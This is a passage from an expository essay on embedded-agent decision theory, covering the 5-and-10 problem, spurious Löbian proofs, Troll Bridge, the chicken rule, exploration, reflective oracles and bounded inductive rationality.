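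Spohn also argues that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own acts, because it chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz suggests in reply that these probabilities could help the agent decide which options to consider. James Joyce, who published the accuracy argument for coherence, gives them a larger role. His paper *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) analyses a case by Andy Egan in which you can shoot a bad king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people miss, and 30% of people have it. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of the others.

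At first your probability of having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is a reason to expect that you will shoot. But given that you shoot, the probability of the lesion is 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, and shooting is worth −5. If you expect not to shoot, the probability of the lesion falls to 0.125 and shooting is worth 7.5. Joyce thinks you should act on your expected values only after taking this information into account. In the version he prefers, your probabilities settle at 0.4 for shooting and 0.5 for the lesion, and both acts are worth 0. This account of deliberation can't be stated without assigning probabilities to your own acts.

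Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. Philosophers who follow Frank Ramsey would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's own act. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, a view close to Levi's. Liu and Price's diagnosis is plausible for people, but a program may contain a component that proves theorems about the program's own output, and those theorems can affect its choice whether we call them beliefs or intentions.

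### How an agent can prove that it should take $5

An agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and all it cares about is money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this example to show how self-knowledge can go wrong. The universe is a program U that outputs 10 if the agent takes $10 and 5 if it takes $5. The agent is a program A that has the code of both programs and follows three steps:

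1. Spend a long time searching for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

This looks sensible, because the agent takes $5 only if it can prove that $5 is better. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states that, for every sentence P,

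if PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.

The sentence "□P → P" states that if PA proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem implies that PA proves this sentence only when it also proves P, though one might expect PA to prove it for every P. We can derive the theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "□P → P" but does not prove P. Then PA stays consistent if we add not-P as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves both "□P → P" and not-P, so it proves that PA does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that PA together with not-P is consistent. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

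Now let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The argument continues as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent's search will find a proof in which x is greater than y, so A outputs 5.
2. U then outputs 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because A does not output 10. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false.
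4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 by examining the code of the two programs. It therefore proves "□S → S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is a valid proof that an action has a bad outcome, and it exists only because the agent will not take that action. PA hasn't proved anything false. It also proves the expected sentence, "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10". The two claims about $10 are compatible, and together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10.

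The agent's belief about the $10 makes itself true, so the mistake is stable, whereas any confident belief about the probabilistic liar undermines itself. The agent can keep rechecking the proof and will find no error, and it will never see what would happen if it took the $10.

Step 1 has a gap, because the agent stops searching after some time, whereas □S covers proofs of any length. The argument works only if a proof of S is short enough for the agent to find. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which fills this gap when the limit is large enough.

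### Does it matter which proof comes first?

The agent's program treats the two bills differently, since it takes $5 if it finds a suitable proof and $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant therefore also consider an agent that looks for any proof that gives a payoff for each act, then takes the act with the higher payoff. This agent's choice depends on which proof it finds first.

If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs follow directly from the code of U and so have a very short proof. But this depends on U being simple. Suppose we replace U with a program that provably gives the same outputs but is much harder to analyse. A correct proof about the $10 now requires an analysis of the complicated code. A spurious proof doesn't, because it relies only on the fact that the agent won't take the $10. The spurious proof may then be shorter, in which case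 the agent takes $5.

Searching for short proofs first therefore does not guarantee a good choice. It is least reliable when the consequences of an act are hard to work out, as they usually would be for an agent in a realistic environment.

### Why probabilities do not solve the problem

An agent might avoid proofs and compare expected payoffs. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given an act A is

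P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't do A, then P(A) = 0 and the formula gives 0/0. This must happen to an agent that knows its own program and has coherent probabilities, because its output comes from a finite computation. It gives probability 1 to the act it will take and 0 to every other act, so it can't use the formula to compare that act with the alternatives.

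Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by this ratio. An agent could then have a value for P(B given A) even when P(A) is 0. This removes the undefined expression, but it doesn't tell the agent what the value should be. An agent that assigned probability 1 to getting nothing, given that it takes the $10, would still choose the $5.

A very small probability is hardly better. Suppose an agent that hasn't fully worked out how the universe behaves gives probability 0.999 to taking $5, and divides the remaining 0.001 as follows:

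| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| It takes the $10 and receives $10 | 0.0001 |
| It takes the $10 and receives nothing | 0.0009 |

Given that it takes the $10, the agent expects to receive 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it takes the $5. If the probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0009 were swapped, it would expect $9 and take the $10. The decision depends on how the agent divides one thousandth of its total probability, and experience won't correct that division if the agent never takes the $10.

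A logical inductor can make the same mistake. Its guarantees imply that the errors in the probabilities it assigns to such sentences shrink towards 0. But if the probability of "the agent takes the $10" also shrinks towards 0, the ratio of two tiny probabilities can remain badly wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that a real agent's uncertainty about its hardware is always enough to avoid these problems. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still go wrong within that 95%. Second, the remaining uncertainty may concern the wrong possibilities. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do many other foolish things, so it expects a disaster if it goes right. This estimate correctly describes what would follow from the damage,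 but it isn't evidence about whether the right-hand path is a good one. If it is the agent's only reason for always going left, the agent has made a mistake.

Forcing the agent to try each act occasionally would give it some relevant experience, though this remedy has problems of its own.

### The troll under the bridge

An agent can block spurious proofs by following the *chicken rule*, which makes it immediately take any act it proves it won't take. If PA is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it will avoid an act. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which agents with this kind of protection still reason in a circle. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

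An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, "faulty logic" means that PA is inconsistent, and the payoffs are:

- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent;
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent;
- 0 if the agent does not cross.

The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, my payoff is that" and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. It can easily prove that staying put pays 0, so it will cross only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

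1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0. Since PA also proves that crossing pays −10, PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by working through the agent's program. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

If PA proves X, then X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X. The agent concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it doesn't cross.

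The decision not to cross the bridge is understandable. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, because it has no evidence that PA is inconsistent.

### When the agent can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better. If it assigns probability p to the possibility that it would be crossing for a bad reason, its expected payoff from crossing is 10(1 − p) − 10p. This is positive whenever p is below 1/2, and most of us would put the probability that PA is inconsistent far lower.

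Demski describes an agent that is certain of every theorem of PA and follows these rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher expected payoff, and stays put if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the first rule makes the agent cross.

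Suppose again that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of X, so the reason it crossed can't be that it expected a payoff above 0. It must have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that X is true if PA proves it, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove X. The agent therefore expects a payoff of −10 from crossing and refuses to cross.

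The size of the loss from an explosion makes no difference. If the loss were only 0.000001, an ordinary calculation would favour crossing unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. The agent still refuses to cross, because the proof makes it certain that there would be an explosion.

Demski argues that the agent doesn't need to be logically omniscient for this to happen, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. He also reports, without giving the proof, that the result extends to an agent based on logical induction that occasionally explores at random. This agent may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 each time, then find the argument and stop crossing. Extending the result to bounded agents takes more care than the omniscient case, because the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a finite collection of proofs.

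### Is it a mistake not to cross?

One commenter on the post thinks the agent's reasoning in the simplest version is sane. If the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent is right not to cross.

Demski replies with an analogy to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out its consequences on the board, rather than assume that making it would show that he had gone mad and would play the rest of the game terribly. Otherwise he might avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because he always avoids it. Demski also objects that the agent reasons as though crossing a bridge could make PA inconsistent.

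The commenter isn't persuaded by this second objection. Suppose a man will jump off a roof if and only if he can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise. If he jumps, we learn that his reasoning is faulty, but jumping didn't make it faulty. The commenter also asks for a chess-like game in which an agent that requires proofs would make this mistake. Demski admits that such cases are rare, but he cares about them because they test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently. He concedes that this test may be too hard for any theory to pass.

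Another reader points out that the argument depends on details of the agent's program, such as how it breaks ties. Demski answers that one can change the troll to match. If the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can treat a tie as a bad reason too, and the proof works as before. Small repairs to the agent therefore won't help, although the problem is then tailored to each agent.

The strongest evidence of a mistake is in the probabilistic version. An agent whose program weighed the odds and crossed would receive 10 from the same troll, while Demski's agent receives 0. A designer who can choose between the two programs does worse with the one that refuses, even if X is true of Demski's agent because, given its program, it could cross only for the bad reason.

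Demski compares the problem to the *smoking lesion*, a standard example in decision theory. In this example, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by how probable the outcomes are given that the agent does it, so it advises against smoking, even though abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. In *Troll Bridge*, inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion. It would make the agent cross and also make the troll destroy the bridge. In both cases, the agent treats its own act as evidence of a hidden fault.

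Spohn wanted to exclude act probabilities partly to prevent this kind of inference. He blamed them for what he considered wrong answers in earlier decision theories. But excluding them isn't enough, because the agent in the simplest version of the bridge problem has no probabilities and still makes the inference, by adding "I cross" to its axioms and examining what follows.

### Supposing something logically impossible

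To choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did things it won't actually do. Philosophers call statements about such cases counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account, which says that "if p were true, q would be true" holds when, of the possible worlds where p is true, q is true in those most similar to ours. To evaluate "if I struck this match, it would light", we imagine a world where someone strikes the match and everything else is as close to our world as possible.

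When the agent is a known program, this account fails. If A outputs 5, then PA refutes "A outputs 10" just as it refutes 2 + 2 = 5. There is no possible world in which this program outputs 10, so on the standard account every counterfactual that begins "if A output 10" is true, including "the agent would get $10" and "the agent would get nothing". The agent needs a theory that accepts only the first of these. Philosophers call such counterfactuals *counterpossibles*. Demski and Garrabrant call them "counterlogicals" and observe that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning can't handle them.

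People seem to handle the choice between the bills easily. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and asks herself what would happen if she took the $5. She may come up with an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she still sees that taking the $5 is worse. The formal agent loses money because its absurd prediction is about the better option.

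The right answer also seems obvious to an outside reader, but only because the problem comes already divided into an agent and a universe with a gap where the agent goes. This division lets us replace the agent with one that takes the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent itself is part of the universe and has to find the division. If the universe U contained the agent's calculation rewritten in a different form, there would be no obvious place to insert a different output.

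The division is even harder when the universe contains copies of the agent. Suppose two identical programs each decide whether to cooperate. If one supposes that its own output is different, it has to decide whether the other's output changes too. Changing only one output means supposing that the same program gives two different results, while changing both treats the agent as if it controlled its copy. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea of an agent counting exact copies as fully under its control and similar programs as much less so, but they note that nobody has explained how to calculate the degree of control.

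Impossible worlds can contain a program that outputs 10 even though PA proves that it outputs 5. To use them to evaluate its options, the agent would still need to know which of these worlds are most similar to ours. It wants to change the output while keeping the rest of arithmetic and the rules for the payoffs. But the output follows from the program's code by ordinary arithmetic, so the agent can't consistently change it without changing something else. One proposal uses the lengths of proofs to decide which consequences of an impossible supposition to accept. According to Demski, *Troll Bridge* was originally devised as a counterexample to this proposal.

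## Which designs let an agent predict itself and still decide?

Nobody has a general theory of what would follow if a known program gave a different output. Designers have instead looked for ways to keep an agent's predictions about its own action from distorting its choice. The simplest is the chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take.

### What the chicken rule guarantees

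In the choice between $5 and $10, we can put the rule in front of the search for payoffs:

1. For each act, look for a proof of at most L symbols that the agent won't take it. If one turns up, take that act at once.
2. Look for proofs of at most M symbols that a given act leads to a given payoff, where M is much smaller than L.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff found.

Suppose step 2 found a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. The correct statement, that taking the $10 pays $10, also has a short proof. Together they give a proof, with fewer than L symbols, that the agent doesn't take the $10. Step 1 would therefore have found a proof of this kind, and the agent would have done what PA proves it won't do. The program's run can be verified in PA, so PA would also prove that the agent did it, which would make PA inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no spurious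 proof and takes the $10.

The same argument works whenever PA has a proof of at most M symbols of what the agent gets from each act, including in some problems where the agent faces a copy of itself. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Because the programs are identical, PA has a short proof that they give the same output. Each agent therefore proves that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

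This guarantee is narrow. If the world is complicated and the correct proof has more than M symbols, the argument no longer rules out a spurious proof. An agent whose payoffs are only probable will usually find no proof to act on. The search is also hopeless in practice, because a language with 20 symbols has about 10^130 strings of length 100. The guarantee also depends on PA's consistency, which the agent can't prove, and the Troll Bridge problem is built on that inability.

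### Exploring at random

An agent that learns from experience can follow a milder rule. It ignores its calculations with some small probability ε and picks an act at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. Every act keeps a probability above 0, so the agent never has to divide by zero, and if it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each act leads to. With ε = 1%, an agent that wrongly prefers the $5 will pick up the $10 about 50 times in 10,000 rounds and discover its value. After it switches, occasional random picks of the $5 cost it an average of 2.5 cents a round.

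The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure which act it will take, a probabilistic variant of the chicken rule.

Exploration can still mislead the agent, because a random action may have different results from the same action chosen deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. She won't hire a guard that would steal deliberately, but she can't foresee a random theft. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent and a theft adds 5. The agent correctly records 15 for stealing at random and 10 for honesty. But if it starts to steal deliberately, the interviewer will see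 this in its program and turn it down.

The two copies in the prisoner's dilemma have the same problem. Suppose each copy independently explores 1% of the time, and picks either act with equal probability when it explores.

| What both copies do deliberately | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| Defect | 0.01 | 1.01 |

While both cooperate, an agent that defects at random nearly always meets a cooperating copy, so each agent learns that defecting yields about 1 more. Both switch, and each then gets about 1 instead of 2. Further exploration won't restore cooperation, because an agent that cooperates at random nearly always meets a defector. With the chicken rule, the agents cooperate because they reason about what their shared program does, whereas through exploration each agent learns only what happens when it alone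 departs from that program.

Exploration needs a source of randomness that the agent can't predict, and very little computation beyond that. It is unsuitable when one bad experiment would be fatal, and it can't help an agent that faces a choice only once.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

*Reflective Oracles*, by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, uses randomness only where a definite answer would be contradictory. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in a single step. This one receives a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

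- It answers 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p.
- It answers 0 if that probability is below p.
- It may answer at random, with any probabilities, if that probability is exactly p.

Suppose M asks the oracle about M itself with p = 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If M output 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, and M would always output 0. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer 0 and 1 with equal probability. With p = 0.3, M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. The reflection principle gives the probabilistic liar the same values, but the uncertainty in that case is about an infinitely small difference, while the oracle answers at random.

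The proof that such an oracle exists uses the same fixed-point theorem as the reflection principle:

1. Guess a probability of answering 1 for every question to the oracle, and a probability of outputting 1 for every program.
2. Use the guess to produce new values. The three rules give the new answer probabilities, which may be anything when a program's guessed probability is exactly p.
3. Run each program for one step to get its new output probability. If it tosses a coin, average the guessed values of the two states it could reach. If it consults the oracle, weight those two values by the guessed probabilities of the answers.
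4. The permitted new values form a convex set, and the strict inequalities in the rules give the graph the closedness that the theorem needs. Some guess is therefore a permitted result of itself, and its answer probabilities define a reflective oracle.

For a program that may run forever, the oracle uses some value between the probability that the program outputs 1 and the probability that it doesn't output 0. If the program never halts, the oracle can use any value from 0 to 1, so it doesn't reveal which programs halt.

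An agent can use the oracle to choose between acts 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

and asks whether this is above 1/2. The answer is the act it should take. If act 1 is taking the $10, with u = 1, and act 0 is taking the $5, with u = 0.5, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.75 and the agent takes the $10.

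This works because *Reflective Oracles* assumes that the agent already has a program for what each act would cause. The designer has to divide the agent from the world and supply that program, so the oracle doesn't solve the problem of counterpossibles. It solves the problem that two agents would run forever if they tried to predict each other by simulation.

In the game of matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins if both players show the same side of a coin, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose they show heads with probabilities s₁ and s₂. Player 1 wins with probability s₂ if it shows heads and 1 − s₂ if it shows tails, so its program outputs 1 (for heads) with probability s₂. Player 2's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails and s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, the reverse would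 happen. Both players therefore show heads exactly half the time.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Reflective Oracles* proves that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium there is an oracle that makes them play it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play when a game has several. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect against a copy of themselves because each evaluates its acts while holding the other's act fixed.

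### Learning about players that are learning too

The agents in matching pennies know each other's programs. A more realistic agent starts with a prior over the strategies that others might use and updates it. Its predictions become accurate if its prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth. But this condition is hard to meet when every agent is learning. Suppose each agent considers a list of strategies. Agent 1's best strategy, given its beliefs, may not be on agent 2's list. If agent 2 adds it, agent 2's best strategy may change to one that isn't on agent 1's list, and so on.

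Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, escape this regress by using every strategy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute. An agent can combine these strategies into a single prior that belongs to the same class, and so does a best strategy given that prior. Wyeth and colleagues prove two convergence results under different assumptions:

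- *A known game.* The players repeat one computable game forever, see all the acts, and know their own payoffs. Each maximises its expected discounted reward, using the combined prior for every other player separately. For every ε above 0, there is then, with probability 1, a time after which their play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.
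- *An unknown game.* The game can be any computable one, and it need not repeat. The players don't have to know that other players exist. Each uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, following the best strategy for it for a while, and then drawing again. The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of its best response then tends to 1.

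The second result needs random draws because a player that simply maximises expected reward may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous and never find out.

John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four natural-looking conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues' class fails one of them. The condition is that for every strategy that randomises, the class must contain a deterministic strategy that takes only acts to which the randomising one gives at least some fixed probability. But one strategy in their class queries the oracle in round t to find what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite, so no deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round.

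All of this needs a reflective oracle, and no program can compute one. If a program could, we could use it to list every computable probability distribution over sequences, but a diagonal argument shows that no program can produce that list. A program can approximate some reflective oracles in stages, and so can approximate these agents too, but it can't compute when the approximation has become accurate.

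Wyeth and colleagues themselves doubt that one can justify assuming that all players share the same oracle, except perhaps within a common culture or a single mind. This is a serious weakness. If everyone keeps left according to one driver's oracle and right according to another's, the two drivers collide, even though each predicts the other perfectly according to their own oracle.

The shared oracle is less of a problem when a single agent only makes predictions. Ordinary universal predictors are harder to compute than the hypotheses they consider, so they can't include themselves among those hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that can. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that applies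 the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. Both give the odd bits the same probabilities, so only the even bits affect the comparison. The loss on a bit is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the correct value. If the rule takes k bits to describe, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most k + C, where C is a constant. When k + C is 100, the predictor can give the correct value a probability of 50% or less on at most 100 even bits, and 90% or less on at most 657, however long the sequence runs.

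### Agents that predict their own acts

The players in these games predict one another but plan their own actions. Wyeth and colleagues also consider Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain even about its own strategy. It evaluates each action by predicting what it will do afterwards, as if it were another player, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. With a reflective oracle, the agent's strategy is in the class of strategies it uses for prediction, so its beliefs about itself contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues don't prove that the agent eventually acts optimally. An earlier argument for this assumes that the agent behaves reasonably even after actions it wouldn't normally take, and nobody has shown that any such agent meets this condition.

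In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove the boundary between agent and environment. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes both what the agent will see and what it will do. An agent's own act can therefore be evidence about what similar agents do. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma thinks the other player will match its act with probability m. Cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), so the agent cooperates when m is above 3/4, including with an exact copy, for which m is 1.

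This is evidential decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict. The agents' prior favours universes with short descriptions. A universe whose agents resemble each other has a shorter description, so the agents expect some similarity from the start. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, the agents converge to within ε of a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. To obtain the grain of truth, they prove that a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor exists, and they use it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include all computable universes, so no program can compute it exactly.

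The equilibrium is subjective in that an agent's strategy can be best according to its own beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong about the acts it avoids. The theorem that its predictions become accurate applies only to the history that actually occurs. If the agent believes the $10 bill is worthless and almost never takes it, it may never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to prove that the agents converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities.

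### Decisions from market prices

A logical inductor is computable, so it seems a natural basis for an agent that has to decide in finite time. On day n, the agent could estimate the value of an act from two prices:

price of "I take this act and receive $10" / price of "I take this act",

and similarly for other payoffs. But this ratio can stay badly wrong if both prices tend to 0.

Demski and Garrabrant's exploration rule fixes this. Suppose the agent takes any act whose price is below 1 cent, and otherwise takes the act with the highest estimated value. If it prefers the $5, then "I take the $10 today" is true exactly when its price is below 1 cent. This is the probabilistic liar with threshold 0.01, so its price tends to 1 cent. "I take the $10 and receive $10" is provably equivalent to it, so the difference between the two prices tends to 0. Since the price in the denominator no longer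 tends to 0, the ratio of the prices tends to 1, the estimated value tends to $10, and the agent comes to prefer the $10. If the proportion of days on which the agent explores an act it doesn't prefer converges, its limit is 1%, even though the agent never randomizes.

The repair brings back the problems of exploration, including those in the security guard and copies examples, and it doesn't solve Troll Bridge. The agent also inherits the inductor's impractical running time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests improving the theory with estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

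### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object to any theory that requires a rational agent to randomise. They also avoid asking what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one of finitely many options, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

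1. *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. *Coverage.* For each hypothesis, the agent keeps a list of rounds in which it tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the total reward in those rounds minus the total it promised. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds, or its record falls without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

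In other words, the agent may keep rejecting an attractive promise only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the promises keep failing.

An offer with the same structure as Alice's promotion has two options. Option A always gives a reward of 1/2. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew it would choose A would calculate that B was worth 1 and switch. An inductive agent doesn't make this calculation. The hypothesis "choose A and expect 1/2" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent must not overestimate its reward, it must receive at least 1/2 on average, which requires choosing A in nearly every round. The hypothesis "choose B and expect 1" loses a point from its record at every test, because choosing B gives 0.

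The main guarantee generalises this example. Suppose that in every round, a fast program can identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and can compute Lₜ. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. The agent therefore learns to take the $10. A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to any fast program. Suppose the agent can take either a fixed sum or the value of a distant binary digit of π. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the agent learns to take the fixed sum when that sum is above 1/2 and the digit when the sum is below 1/2.

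Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to construct such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and receives the reward. In round n, the i-th hypothesis also gets an allowance, such as 1/(n·i²). Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always be tested again, but the amount handed out per round tends to 0.

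Suppose the $10 is a reward of 1 and the $5 a reward of 0.5. The first hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 0.99, while the second recommends the $5 and promises 1. Whenever the second outbids the first, it loses at least 0.49. Its allowances over the first million rounds total about 3.6, so it can outbid the first at most seven times in those rounds. The agent therefore keeps testing bad advice forever, but more and more rarely, whereas an agent with a fixed exploration rate keeps losing reward at the same average rate.

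The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers. If they run in time proportional to some function g(t) in round t, the agent's running time is g(t) multiplied by a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent that covers all the hypotheses with this running time can itself run in time proportional to g(t). The auction's small overhead makes it far faster than a logical inductor, but it does not guarantee coherence, because the criterion does not require its estimates for logically related claims to agree.

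The criterion also permits many outcomes when agents play each other. In a game, a player's *maximin* payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed act. In the prisoner's dilemma, this payoff is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two inductive agents always average at least their maximin payoffs in the long run, and that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than that, some pair of inductive agents comes arbitrarily close to it. Such agents can therefore sustain cooperation, or end up in a pattern barely better than constant defection.

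Cooperation can last because the criterion doesn't restrict when the tests take place. If each agent tests "defect" only in rounds when the other also defects, every test yields 1, and any promise that defecting yields 3 fails. If the agents explored independently, they would see defection succeed and stop cooperating. So an agent's judgment of an act still depends on what else differed in the rounds when it tried that act.

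The same is true of Troll Bridge. Suppose an inductive agent meets the simplest troll repeatedly, and PA is consistent. Each time the agent tests the hypothesis "cross and expect the full reward", it receives the full reward, so it learns to cross in nearly every round. But if a troll blew up the bridge only during tests, the hypothesis would fail those tests, and the agent could then refuse to cross forever without violating the criterion.
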